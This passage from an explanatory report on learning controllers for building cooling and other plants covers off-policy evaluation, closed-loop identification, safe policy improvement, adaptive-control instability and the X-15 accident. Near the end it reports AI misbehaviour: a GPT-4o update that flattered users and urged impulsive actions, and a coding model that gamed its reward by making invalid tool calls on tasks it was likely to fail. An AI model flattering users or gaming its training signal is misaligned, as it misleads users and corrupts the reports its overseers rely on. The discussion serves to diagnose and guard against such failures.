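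A locked controller that never explores creates this problem at every decision. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing estimators for ranked lists of items all fail drastically on such logs. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) covers an even harder case, in which the action has not been tried under any circumstances, as would happen if the office installed a tank for storing chilled water. One remedy is to use records from other buildings that tried the action and respond in much the same way, but such records are rarely available.

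No statistical technique removes the difficulty entirely. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if the records don't cover what the best policy would do, the controller can't be improved towards that policy without further assumptions. Those assumptions have to come from physics, a simulator or an engineer's judgement.

Later evaluation needs fewer records if the operator plans for it while the old controller is still running. In a simulation by Douglas and colleagues, a system that varied its choices among ten promising actions out of 10,000 needed 1,000 records to match the accuracy of 100,000 records spread evenly over all the actions. Spreading choices evenly is safest only when nobody knows which policies or actions will matter. Their example is a web page that recommends one item at a time, with no effect on later choices, so the figures don't carry over to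 cooling. The office operator could still apply the same principle by varying the water temperature among the few settings that engineers are seriously considering.

### What a steady plant hides

Good control also makes the plant harder to understand. Let Tₜ be how far a room is above its target temperature, and uₜ the extra cooling. A simple model of the room is

Tₜ₊₁ = aTₜ − buₜ,

where a is the share of the excess warmth that would remain without extra cooling and b is the strength of the cooling. If the controller always sets uₜ = kTₜ, then

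Tₜ₊₁ = (a − bk)Tₜ.

We can find only the value of a − bk from the records. If k = 1 and the excess halves at each step, a = 0.9 and b = 0.4 fit perfectly, but so do a = 0.7 and b = 0.2, and more data of the same kind can't show which pair is right.

The difference matters once someone changes the controller. An engineer who believes the second model might raise k to 5, expecting each error to be 0.3 times the size of the previous one and opposite in sign. If the first model is right, each error will instead be 10 percent larger than the previous one and opposite in sign, so the room will swing between too warm and too cold by increasing amounts.

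*Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives a similar example, in which engineers could determine the properties of a process from open-loop tests but not from data gathered under feedback. However, Hu, Zachariah and colleagues (2025) prove in *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* that ordinary operating data gathered under feedback are sufficient for a class of linear plants if the controller is complex enough, or the delay long enough, relative to the plant.

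Human interventions distort the records in another way, because operators step in mostly in hard cases. Suppose staff start a second chiller on the ten hottest of twenty hot afternoons, and rooms overheat on three of those ten and on one of the other ten. A program that ignores the weather would learn that a second chiller triples the risk of overheating.

Rhee shows how convincing this kind of error can look. Sicker stroke patients received more intensive treatment and had worse outcomes, and the score used to judge treatments partly measured how sick patients were at the start. A learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 on the study's scale, with a p-value of 0.0002, and the result passed a standard check for hidden influences. After Rhee subtracted the part of the score predicted by each patient's initial condition, the advantage fell to 0.0025, which chance could easily explain.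 An office operator can make a similar correction by comparing each afternoon's result with the result expected for its weather and load. This correction doesn't help if staff acted on something the sensors never recorded.

### Test signals, simulators and plant models

The most direct remedy is to add a small, known change dₜ to the controller's output. The room then follows

Tₜ₊₁ = (a − bk)Tₜ − bdₜ.

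Because the operator chose dₜ independently of the temperature, we can work out b from how the next temperature responds. Half a unit of extra cooling lowers the next temperature by 0.2 degrees if b is 0.4, and by 0.1 if b is 0.2.

Hu and colleagues designed a test signal that adjusts as the estimates improve and is meant to keep the disturbance within a chosen limit. In simulations of one plant, estimates made without any test signal improved very slowly, if at all. A standard random signal gave accurate estimates but often moved the output by more than 25 percent of its target value. The adaptive signal was about as accurate and disturbed the plant much less. It still exceeded its limits at the start, when the plant model was poor, so a strict limit gives the least protection at that stage. These early violations were larger with a limit of 12 percent than with one of 20 percent.

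Their method assumes a linear plant and a controller whose formula is known. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) extends the approach to nonlinear plants, but it also needs test signals and a known controller that already keeps the plant stable.

| Remedy | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Small test signals | Supervision, wear, some lost comfort or energy | Breaking limits before the plant model is accurate |
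| Physics-based simulator | Engineering work for each building, slow calculation | A policy that succeeds only because the simulator is wrong |
| Plant model learned from records | Large amounts of varied data | Wrong predictions outside recorded conditions |

Tests on the plant give the best evidence about it, but they can do lasting harm. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that restoring a robot's old software doesn't repair a damaged object. It also cites evidence that adding data a robot collects by itself often brings modest gains that level off or even reverse, so more testing is not always worthwhile.

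The cooling trials described earlier limited that drawback by choosing tests selectively. Luo and colleagues trained several neural networks on the same records. The controller first ruled out any action that the networks predicted would break a limit, a safeguard that depended on the accuracy of those predictions. When exploring, it favoured the remaining actions on which the networks disagreed most, because trying them would provide the most information. At other times, it avoided those actions.

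A control policy can make mistakes in a simulator without affecting the building. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* combines physical equations with learned models of a data centre, updates them with live sensor data, and tests candidate policies in the resulting simulator before using them. In case studies on a real cooling system, this saved up to 4.09 percent of energy compared with conventional control. The combination is a compromise, because detailed airflow simulation is too slow for live control, while purely learned models are fast but generalise poorly. The learned models are still limited by gaps in the records, so if no chiller has failed on a hot afternoon, predictions of what would happen depend on the physical equations alone.

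Learned models can also help judge past actions. *From Data to Valves* (2026) presents a heating and cooling controller that uses one model to choose actions and another to estimate what would have happened without each action. This separation makes sense because, if one model did both, the same error could lead to a bad choice and make it look successful.

For the office, it is reasonable to use models to discard poor candidates first, then run small tests on the quantities the models disagree about. These tests are safest on mild mornings. Tests run then can show how strongly a room responds to cooling, but not how a chiller behaves at full capacity on a hot afternoon.

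### Keeping the old behaviour where records are few

An operator can also accept the gaps in the records and change the policy only where the records are good enough. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) gives a rule for doing this. The operator counts how often each action occurs in each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the old one. It puts the remaining probability on the action with the best estimated result among those that reach the threshold.

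The next table applies the rule to the office, with a threshold of 50. For simplicity, we assume the old policy chose 6.0 °C with probability 0.90, 5.5 °C with 0.08 and 7.0 °C with 0.02 in every situation. The table lists the counts and probabilities for the temperatures in that order.

| Situation | Records at 6.0, 5.5 and 7.0 °C | Best estimated result | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other conditions | 93,744, 8,333 and 2,083 | 7.0 °C | 0, 0 and 1 |
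| Hot, high load, all chillers available | 821, 73 and 18 | 7.0 °C, then 5.5 °C | 0, 0.98 and 0.02 |
| Hot, high load, one chiller out | 43, 4 and 1 | 7.0 °C | 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 |

In ordinary conditions, every action has enough records, so the new policy chooses the best one. On hot afternoons with all chillers available, 7.0 °C looks best, but it has only 18 records, which might all come from one unusually dry afternoon. The rule therefore leaves its probability at 0.02 and moves the other 0.98 to 5.5 °C. With a chiller out of service, no action has 50 records, so the policy stays the same.

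The last row shows the method's main weakness. The method treats a new policy as "safe" if it is not much worse than the old one. The old controller failed in 12 of its 48 decisions in that situation, and the new one keeps the same behaviour.

Laroche and colleagues also proved how many records would guarantee this:

N ≥ 8V²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2 × S × A × 2ˢ/δ).

V is the largest possible total score, ζ is the loss the operator will tolerate, and δ is the accepted chance of a larger loss. S and A are the numbers of situations and actions, and γ sets the weight given to later results. For the office's three situations and three actions, with γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and ζ equal to 5 percent of V, the formula requires about 10 million records of every action in every situation. Collecting that many records of a single combination would take the controller 97 years, even if nothing else ever happened.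 With a threshold of 50, the theorem's limit on the loss is more than 40 times V, so it guarantees nothing.

The evidence for small thresholds therefore comes from experiments. In a simulated grid with 25 squares, Laroche and colleagues repeated the learning 100,000 times. Ordinary learning from records improved the average result but fairly often produced disastrous policies, because even large data sets contained some actions only once or twice, and the program overrated those that happened to turn out well. With thresholds of 5 to 20, the new rule largely avoided this. In a simulated helicopter task, ordinary learning did worse on average than the old policy, while thresholds of 8 or more improved both the average and the worst tenth of 300 runs. The helicopter's state varies continuously, so the researchers counted similar states as partial matches, which makes the count depend on how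 they defined similarity.

The original method needs the old policy's probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) covers the case where they have to be estimated from the records. Recent work has dealt with the shortage of data and the narrow meaning of "safe".

In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) pool records from different situations when engineers know that those situations share a probability. If a fan motor is equally likely to stall in mild and hot weather, for example, records from both can be used for one estimate. In some simulated tasks, pooling achieved the same results with less than a hundredth of the data. But one wrong estimate then affects several situations, and the worst runs sometimes did worse than the old policy. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 suppressed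 this in the task where the researchers tried it. Pooling also fails if the engineers are wrong about what the situations share, as they would be if heat made the motor stall more often.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address the problem of an unsafe old policy by building a shield from the same records. For each action, they estimate the probabilities of what happens next and add a margin of

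η = √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)),

where N is the number of records and δ the accepted chance of error for one estimate. The shield blocks any action whose worst-case probability of leading to an unsafe state is too high, even if the old policy used it often.

Suppose 11 of the office's 12 failures with a chiller out occurred at 6.0 °C. If each decision is treated as a single step and δ = 0.05, the estimated failure rate is 26 percent and the margin is 21 points, so the worst case is about 46 percent. The other two settings have so few records that their worst cases exceed 90 percent. If the limit is 20 percent, no action meets it, and the shield falls back on the actions whose worst cases are closest to it. When the records show that the old behaviour is unacceptable but don't contain a better one, the operator should give that situation to a fallback controller.

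In four simulated tasks, with 1,000 runs for each experiment, the shield helped most when data were scarce. In the largest task, a maze game, the worst 1 percent of shielded runs did better on average than all unshielded runs did on average. The guarantee assumes that engineers know which states are unsafe and which changes of state are possible. It also assumes that every state has at least one acceptable action, which is false in the office example.

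All these methods work with lists of situations and actions. *Deep SPI* (2025) argues that the classic approach doesn't suit complex settings with continuous states, and uses learned models of the plant instead. An operator can easily check a count, but a learned model's accuracy in rare conditions is uncertain. A new policy produced by any of these methods still needs a trial in shadow mode, where it runs on live readings without controlling anything, before a staged release.

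### Removing critical situations with SAVE

A count threshold decides what to change between versions. The 2026 method SAVE is meant for a controller already in service that starts to meet conditions its designers didn't plan for. Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, demonstrate it on a simplified simulation of an autonomous ship. Its situations combine the density of two types of vessel nearby with the time left before a possible collision. Before deployment, tests provide the probability of moving from each situation to every other and to each named failure. During operation, SAVE repeats the following steps:

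1. It updates these probabilities from what the ship encounters.
2. It calculates the probability of each failure within the next 50 situations, starting from the present one.
3. If a probability exceeds its limit, it finds the situation with the largest excess.
4. It marks that situation as one where the ship must stop, and recalculates.
5. It continues until every requirement holds or it has excluded the maximum number of situations.

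The revised controller stops when it reaches an excluded situation. If several controllers tested before deployment are available, SAVE picks one that meets the requirements and is least likely to enter unplanned conditions. It does not retrain a neural network, so the operator avoids the unpredictable side effects of new parameters.

The researchers randomly changed the probabilities in 20 variants, each of which broke at least one requirement. SAVE restored the requirements in 14 of them with at most four exclusions. It failed in the other six, where the calculated probability of a near collision was above 99 percent before SAVE intervened.

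The requirements were very loose. Over 50 situations, the probability of having too little time to react had to stay below 99 percent, and the probability of a near collision below 95 percent. A ship with a 5.8 percent chance of a near collision in every situation would meet the second requirement. The experiment shows that the procedure can bring a calculated probability under a limit, but not that the resulting ship is safe.

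SAVE's guarantee applies to its model of situations. It assumes that the sensors identify the present situation correctly, that engineers named every relevant failure beforehand, and that the updated probabilities are accurate, even though a new danger may have produced few records. It also assumes that the next situation depends only on the present one. A slowly overheating chiller would violate this last assumption, because its risk depends on how long it has been running.

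The most doubtful assumption is that an excluded situation can no longer lead to a failure. SAVE's model removes every route from that situation to a failure, so excluding it automatically lowers the calculated risk. For the ship, exclusion represents an emergency stop, but a stopped ship can still be hit. In the office, excluding hot afternoons with a chiller out of service would mean handing control to the fallback controller while the rooms continued to warm. The operator would have to add the fallback's failure rate in those conditions to the model before relying on the result.

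## Instability when a controller learns while in control

SAVE changes where a ship may operate and which tested controller it uses, but it does not change the parameters of any controller. Live learning adds a second feedback loop around the control loop, because the readings also change the parameters, which determine how the controller responds to later readings. Engineers can test the two loops separately, find nothing wrong with either, and still get an unstable system when they connect them.

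### Two sound parts that fail together

Let x be the error in some controlled quantity, such as the difference between a temperature and its target. Without control, the error would grow by 20 percent at each step, and a constant disturbance adds another 0.1. The controller corrects by subtracting k times the error:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − k(t)x(t) + 0.1.

Engineers call k the gain. If k is fixed, the error has a steady value, and each step multiplies any departure from that value by 1.2 − k. Departures shrink toward zero if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1, so the loop is stable for k between 0.2 and 2.2. Below 0.2, the correction is too weak to stop the error from growing. Above 2.2, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove, and the error swings back and forth by growing amounts. A controller with k = 1.2 works well because the multiplier is zero and the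 error settles at 0.1 after a single step.

Now add a learning rule:

k(t+1) = k(t) + 0.1x(t)².

The controller responds more and more strongly while any error remains, and stops learning when the error is gone. Without the disturbance, this rule stabilises the same unstable plant with no prior knowledge of it. With k starting at 0 and the error at 1, the error rises to 1.32, drops below 0.1 by the eighth step and keeps shrinking, while k levels off at 0.73.

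The trouble starts when the disturbance and the learning rule are both present. For a given k, the steady error is 0.1/(k − 0.2), which never reaches zero. Each step therefore raises k by about 0.001/(k − 0.2)². Adding up these small increases gives

(k − 0.2)³ ≈ 1 + 0.003t,

so a controller that starts at k = 1.2 crosses the limit of 2.2 after about 2,300 steps.

| Step | Gain k | Error x | Corrective action kx | Share of a sudden knock left after ten steps |
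|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 1.79 | 0.063 | 0.113 | 0.5% |
| 1,500 | 1.97 | 0.057 | 0.111 | 7% |
| 2,000 | 2.11 | 0.052 | 0.111 | 40% |
| 2,333 | 2.20 | 0.050 | 0.110 | 100% |

The error may not visibly change at step 2,333 and can stay near 0.05 until something disturbs the system. By about step 2,750, k has reached 2.3. If a small disturbance then moves the error by 0.01, the swings grow by about 10 percent a step, and every swing raises k further. The error passes 1 after about 40 steps and passes 400 about six steps later. The system can't recover, because the rule never lowers k. With one step every five minutes, the controller would take eight days to reach the limit but less than four hours to collapse after the disturbance.

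### Why performance figures give little warning

Over those eight days, the error falls by half and the controller does slightly less work. In a monthly report, this would look like a success for live learning. The cumulative-sum test described earlier, set to detect a rising average error, would not raise an alarm.

Counting failures is just as misleading. By the rule for failure-free records, 2,333 good decisions give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.13 percent. But that calculation assumes a constant failure rate, and here each successful decision brings the controller closer to failing.

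The last column of the table does show a warning sign. At the start, the controller corrects the error from a single disturbance in one step, but by step 2,000, two fifths of the error remains after ten steps, and it changes sign at each step. On a plant with small random disturbances, the variance of the error would then be about six times its starting value, even though the average had improved. An operator can check the decision records for slower recovery and errors that alternate in sign.

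Recording k with every decision would be even simpler if someone knows its limit. For a neural network with thousands of parameters, nobody has a single number to compare with 2.2, so measuring the recovery from small disturbances is more practical.

### The X-15's adaptive control system

The best-documented accident involving such a system was that of an X-15, an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. At high altitude its control surfaces had almost no air to push against, while lower down the same movement had a large effect, so no single gain suited a whole flight. One of the three aircraft had a control system that set its own gains. It adjusted one number for each axis of rotation, far fewer than a neural network has, but it did so continuously and from live readings.

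NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the system raised each gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a set size. In the example's terms, the system searched for the upper limit on k and stayed close to it.

This brought benefits over 65 flights. The system damped the aircraft's motion earlier in re-entry than the fixed-gain systems on the other two aircraft, and NASA judged it superior for flights outside the atmosphere. On a simulator, it kept the aircraft flyable after engineers changed its aerodynamics so much that a pilot couldn't fly it unaided.

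Its weakness was that it relied on one small oscillation to show where the limit was. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, explain that turbulence, electrical noise or the pilot's movements could resemble the oscillation and cause the system to lower the gain unnecessarily. Large, slow signals could also saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation, causing the gain to climb too far. NASA reports two flights on which saturation left the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll.

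Both errors occurred on 15 November 1967. The timeline in Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, together with the account by Thompson and Welsh, gives this sequence:

1. One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment on the wing began to arc, and electrical noise drove the gains down.
2. The aircraft steered above the atmosphere with small rockets, which the system switched on when the average gain passed 90 percent and off when it fell to 60 percent. The low gains kept them off for most of the climb and descent outside the atmosphere, and no instrument told the pilot.
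3. The pilot, Michael Adams, switched to manual rocket control, apparently misread a display, and turned the aircraft until it was flying sideways. It began to spin at about 73 kilometres.
4. During the spin, large commands and fast rotation hid the oscillation, and the gains rose to their maximum.
5. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 37 kilometres and fell into denser air, where the maximum gain was far too high. The tail surfaces swung back and forth as fast as they could move. Because the same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, Adams lost both.
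6. Seventeen seconds after these swings began, the aircraft started to break up.

In the worked example, k gradually rises above a fixed limit, whereas in the X-15's final dive the gain was already at its maximum and the limit fell below it as the air grew denser.

Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from these swings, but they also blame the untested experiment, the lack of warnings and ground controllers who continued the mission despite seeing signs of trouble. They think Adams could probably have prevented the swings by disengaging the adaptive system when he took manual control. Thompson and Welsh also point to several causes, but conclude that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", since its purpose was to cope with such conditions. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), this was the only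 accident up to that year to kill a crew member on an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

Thompson and Welsh also question whether the aircraft needed the adaptive system. Fixed gains had given satisfactory handling at more than six times the speed of sound, and engineers could have prepared several fixed settings for different conditions. They advise designers to check that an adaptive system has distinct advantages over a simpler one before accepting its complexity. The office operator can likewise ask whether live learning is needed, since tested settings for summer and winter might achieve most of the benefit.

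### What the stability proofs left out

Early adaptive systems came with no guarantee of stability. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace much of the field to a rule published in 1958:

dθ/dt = −γ e ∂e/∂θ.

Here e is the difference between the plant's output and the desired output, θ is the parameter, and γ sets the speed of learning. The rule moves θ in whichever direction reduces the squared error, as neural network training still does. Researchers soon found that the rule could become unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged well behind the measurement. Over the next two decades they developed better rules and proved that the error would shrink towards zero.

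Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed how much those proofs depended on their assumptions. The theorems required engineers to know certain features of the plant's structure exactly, including how directly an action affects the output, and did not account for persistent disturbances. Real plants have these disturbances, and they always have unmodelled dynamics, meaning fast effects that the model leaves out, such as a bending structure or a lag in a valve.

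The algorithms multiplied the error by another signal from the loop and added up the products over time. If both signals contain the same lasting oscillation, the products can have a non-zero average, and the sum grows without limit. In the worked example, x² has the same effect because it is never negative.

Rohrs and colleagues simulated a simple plant with two fast effects missing from the controller's model. With a steady command and a small oscillating disturbance, the output appeared to settle while a parameter drifted until the system became unstable. A constant disturbance eventually did the same. The drift occurred at every disturbance frequency they tried, and they concluded that nobody could use the existing algorithms with confidence. The paper was controversial, and when a journal published it as Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), the editor noted that it had "spurred much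 discussion" and added a commentary.

They also found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. In the worked example, which follows the same law, reducing the disturbance from 0.1 to 0.01 extends the time to instability from 2,300 steps to about 233,000, or more than two years at one step every five minutes. Even a year-long trial of this controller would end before the instability appeared.

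### Remedies and what they give up

According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, some researchers in the 1980s responded by changing the learning rule, and others relied on commands varied enough to keep the parameters from drifting. The table shows results for the worked example with changes to the learning rule, along with slower learning, calculated from the example's equations.

| Remedy | Change to the example | Result | What it gives up |
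|---|---|---|---|
| No learning from small errors | Learn only if the error exceeds 0.12 | k stays at 1.2 | Errors up to 0.12 persist; protection ends if the disturbance exceeds 0.24 |
| Leakage | Remove 0.1% of k at each step | k settles at about 1.14 | The controller forgets; protection ends if the disturbance exceeds about 0.3 |
| Bounds on parameters | Never let k exceed 2 | k stops at 2 | No adaptation beyond the bound, even when the plant needs it |
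| Slower learning | Replace 0.1 with 0.01 in the rule | k crosses the limit after 81 days instead of 8 | Slower response to real changes; the drift continues |

Ignoring small errors works only if engineers know roughly how large the disturbance can get. If they set the error threshold too low, drift resumes, and if they set it too high, the controller stops learning while it still performs poorly.

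Leakage can cause a new kind of instability. Suppose the disturbance in the example disappears. The error goes to zero, so nothing pushes k up, and leakage lowers k below 0.2 after about 1,700 steps. The plant is then unstable, and any error grows until it is large enough to raise k again. Engineers call such episodes bursting. *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) shows that several widely used algorithms can produce bursting when the data lack variety. Letting k leak towards a trusted value such as 1.2, rather than towards zero, prevents this failure, but it also pulls the controller back to its old behaviour when the plant really has changed.

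Bounds are the easiest remedy to check, but they have to suit the plant in its current condition. If a repair makes the equipment respond twice as strongly, the stability limit in the example falls from 2.2 to 1.1, and a bound of 2 no longer prevents instability. The X-15 system also had a maximum gain, and in the final dive that maximum was the problem. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, proves that a suitable form of bounding keeps an adaptive system robust to unmodelled dynamics. The proof covers linear plants whose sensors measure the full state, and few buildings meet either condition.

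Slower learning gives a monitor ten times as long to notice the drift but doesn't stop it, so the extra 73 days aren't evidence of safety.

Varied data address the cause, the lack of information in steady operation described earlier. In the example, a learning rule that estimates the plant's response and the disturbance separately could use the variation to tell them apart. The variation wouldn't help the simple rule used here, which raises k whatever the cause of the error.

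An operator also has to choose test signals that vary at frequencies where the plant model is still accurate. When Rohrs and colleagues varied the command at 16.1 radians per second, a frequency at which lag in the loop made corrections reinforce errors, the system became unstable. They observed no instability with a slightly larger variation at half that frequency. *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984) likewise finds that persistent variation plays a major role when disturbances and unmodelled dynamics interact.

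### Trying actions on a live plant

A controller that learns live may also try actions it wouldn't otherwise take, to find out what they do. Annaswamy and Fradkov recount that the control theorist Feldbaum described a conflict this creates in 1960. The controller of an uncertain plant has to probe in order to learn, but too much probing harms control. It therefore also has to act cautiously to keep the plant stable, which leaves it little to learn from if taken too far.

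The controllers in the previous section had fixed parameters during testing. If a controller is still learning, a test also changes the controller, and how much depends on what it has already learned. Suppose the controller in the example tries an unusual action that raises the error by 0.5. At k = 1.2, the effect is gone after one step, and k rises only to 1.24. At k = 2.1, the same action makes the error swing back and forth. Each swing raises k, which passes 2.2 after six steps. The error exceeds 1 after 17 steps and keeps growing. Without the test, k would have taken almost 400 more steps to reach the limit.

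An exploratory action that was harmless last week can therefore be dangerous today. A shield may not prevent this, because the action itself might stay within every safety limit. The operator can reduce the risk by pausing parameter updates during the action and for some time afterwards, then examining the response before learning resumes. It also makes sense to start with a much smaller action and confirm that its effect dies out quickly.

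### What flight tests of learning controllers have shown

Later work shows that adaptive controllers can cope with changes that a fixed design could not handle. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008) simulated the X-15 and its control system in detail. They modelled the electrical fault as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in one control surface. Under the old control system, the simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, departed from its path and went into a spin, much as in the accident. It completed the flight with the same fault when flown by a modern adaptive controller that allowed for the limits of the control surfaces.

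Dydek and colleagues conclude that a modern controller would have made every X-15 flight safe, but the simulation supports a narrower claim. It tested a type of fault that the new controller was designed to handle, whereas NASA's accounts describe noise that lowered the gains and switched off the steering rockets.

NASA's Learn-to-Fly software estimates how an aircraft behaves while it is flying and updates the control laws from those estimates. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes a flight test in which engineers used the inboard flaps to remove the aircraft's natural stability in roll. They had aimed to make it unstable but only made it neutral, so that it neither corrected a roll nor made it worse. With the software in control, the aircraft rolled back and forth a few times on both attempts and then navigated as expected. A pilot flying it by remote control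 in the same state had large roll oscillations on the first attempt and did better on the second, but found it difficult.

The learning controller coped with a change for which a fixed controller might have had the wrong settings. It also made large errors while learning, which the test could tolerate because it took place at a safe altitude. The pilot took off and landed in the normal, stable configuration. A hospital ventilator or a car in traffic has no comparable margin for error.

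### Online active learning

Adaptive control has traditionally worked with few parameters. In *Online Active Learning Architecture for Safety-Critical Control Systems*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to extend it to large neural networks. They argue that a network with fixed parameters has to interpret every new condition through what it learned before deployment, and that more training data can't fully solve this. They cite driverless cars that have repeatedly hit stationary emergency vehicles.

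In their design, one network compresses the sensor readings into a smaller set of numbers, and another uses those numbers to reconstruct the readings. The difference between the measured and the reconstructed readings, e, drives the learning, so nobody has to label the data. If J describes how strongly the output depends on each parameter, the basic update is

Δθ = λJᵀe,

where λ is the learning rate.

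A network that has to reproduce a reading it receives could copy it, reaching zero error without learning anything about the plant. The design therefore makes the network predict one sensor's readings from another's, or the present reading from an earlier one and an estimate of what has changed. In the office, for instance, a network might predict room temperatures from readings at the chillers. Some versions also calculate a separate error at each layer, because a single error at the output can shrink to almost nothing, or grow enormously, as it passes back through many layers.

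To keep the parameters from running away, Shen and colleagues add damping:

dθ/dt + κθ = λJᵀe.

The term κθ is a form of leakage and has the same drawback. As written, it pulls the parameters towards zero rather than towards their values from training, so only a lasting error can hold them in place. If a single parameter predicts a constant reading of 1, and κ is a tenth of λ, the prediction settles at 0.91.

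The argument for stability treats the total squared error as a kind of energy. If the inputs and measurements change much more slowly than the controller learns, each update reduces that energy or leaves it unchanged. This is a reasonable first step, but a live plant can easily violate the condition, because disturbances continue and the controller's own actions change the readings. The worked example also shows that the parameters can leave safe limits even as the error shrinks. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that accurate outputs don't guarantee well-behaved parameters. They leave the full stability conditions to a companion paper and experiments to later studies.

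The equations also update a model that predicts readings, but they do not specify how a controller would turn those predictions into actions. Even a proof that the predictions converge would not show that the plant stays stable when the controller uses them.

The design is a serious proposal for a real problem, but there is no experimental evidence yet that it works on a plant. The office operator can already use part of it at little risk, by letting a separate model learn to predict the readings and treating large prediction errors as an alarm. If the controller itself has to adapt while in service, the case is strongest for adapting one or two parameters, such as a correction for a chiller's declining capacity, within bounds that engineers have checked against the present plant.

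## How operational data can teach a controller the wrong behaviour

Bounds on a parameter can keep a learning controller stable, but it can still learn behaviour its operator doesn't want. The records it learns from may reinforce a bad habit, leave out the conditions that matter most, repeat the controller's own mistakes or contain false readings. These problems affect both live learning and batch updates, because both train on the same records. With a batch update, engineers have a chance to catch the error before the new version controls anything.

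### Flawed measures of success

Training changes a policy to raise its score, and anything the score omits can get worse. The office controller's score includes only electricity use and room temperature. If starting a chiller twelve times a day instead of three saves 2 percent of the electricity and keeps the rooms within limits, each update will favour more starts. The score will improve, but the extra starts will wear out the compressor.

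The best-documented case involves a chat model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened:

1. Engineers combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.
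2. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.
3. The standard tests looked good, and the few users who tried the model liked it. No test measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April.
4. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

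OpenAI calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment, but a made-up example shows how an extra reward can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings average 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.95 for the flattering one. Training on quality alone would favour the honest answer, but if engineers add the ratings at half weight, the honest answer totals 1.15 and the flattering one 1.175, so training starts to favour flattery.

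A plant controller has an advantage over a chat model because it can be scored on physical measurements, which agreeable behaviour can't influence. But its faults may take longer to find. Millions of conversations exposed the fault in GPT-4o within days, whereas a controller in one office building might run for months before it meets the conditions that reveal a fault. Restoring an old chat model also mostly solves the problem for new conversations, while a faulty controller can cause physical damage, such as compressor wear, that remains after the old version is restored.

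A score can also mislead when engineers leave out some records. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a coding model that they retrain on users' responses, test and release as often as every five hours. The model can call tools, for example to read a file. The engineers at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures were not counted. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

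An office operator could make the same mistake by discarding every decision that ended with the fallback controller taking over, on the reasonable grounds that the fallback is partly responsible for the outcome. The learned controller would then not be penalised for driving the building into conditions where the fallback has to take over.

The usual sign of a flawed measure is a score that improves while something outside it gets worse. An operator can watch for this by tracking quantities that training doesn't use, such as compressor starts, humidity, complaints and the share of records discarded, and by setting limits on them before training begins. OpenAI now also lets concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

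These checks work only for problems that someone thought to measure or happened to notice. They also weaken with use, because if engineers repeatedly pick the version with the fewest compressor starts, compressor starts become part of the target. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than in a simulator, and that each attempt to cheat works like a bug report. Their process brought several improvements, including a 3.13 percent fall in dissatisfied follow-up messages. Their argument is weaker for a cooling plant, because the people in the rooms can't see the compressor.

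### Forgetting rare situations

Retraining a neural network can change what it does even in situations it handled well. If the training data contain no examples of such a situation, nothing counteracts the change. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

Suppose the office controller trains on a store of its last 30 days of decisions, 8,640 in all. If the summer's last heat wave ends on 20 August, the last decisions made in hot weather leave the store in the third week of September. The controller then goes through about nine monthly updates without any hot-weather data before the next hot weather, and each update can change how it responds to heat. Operators can't see such a change in the live performance figures, because there are no hot afternoons to test it.

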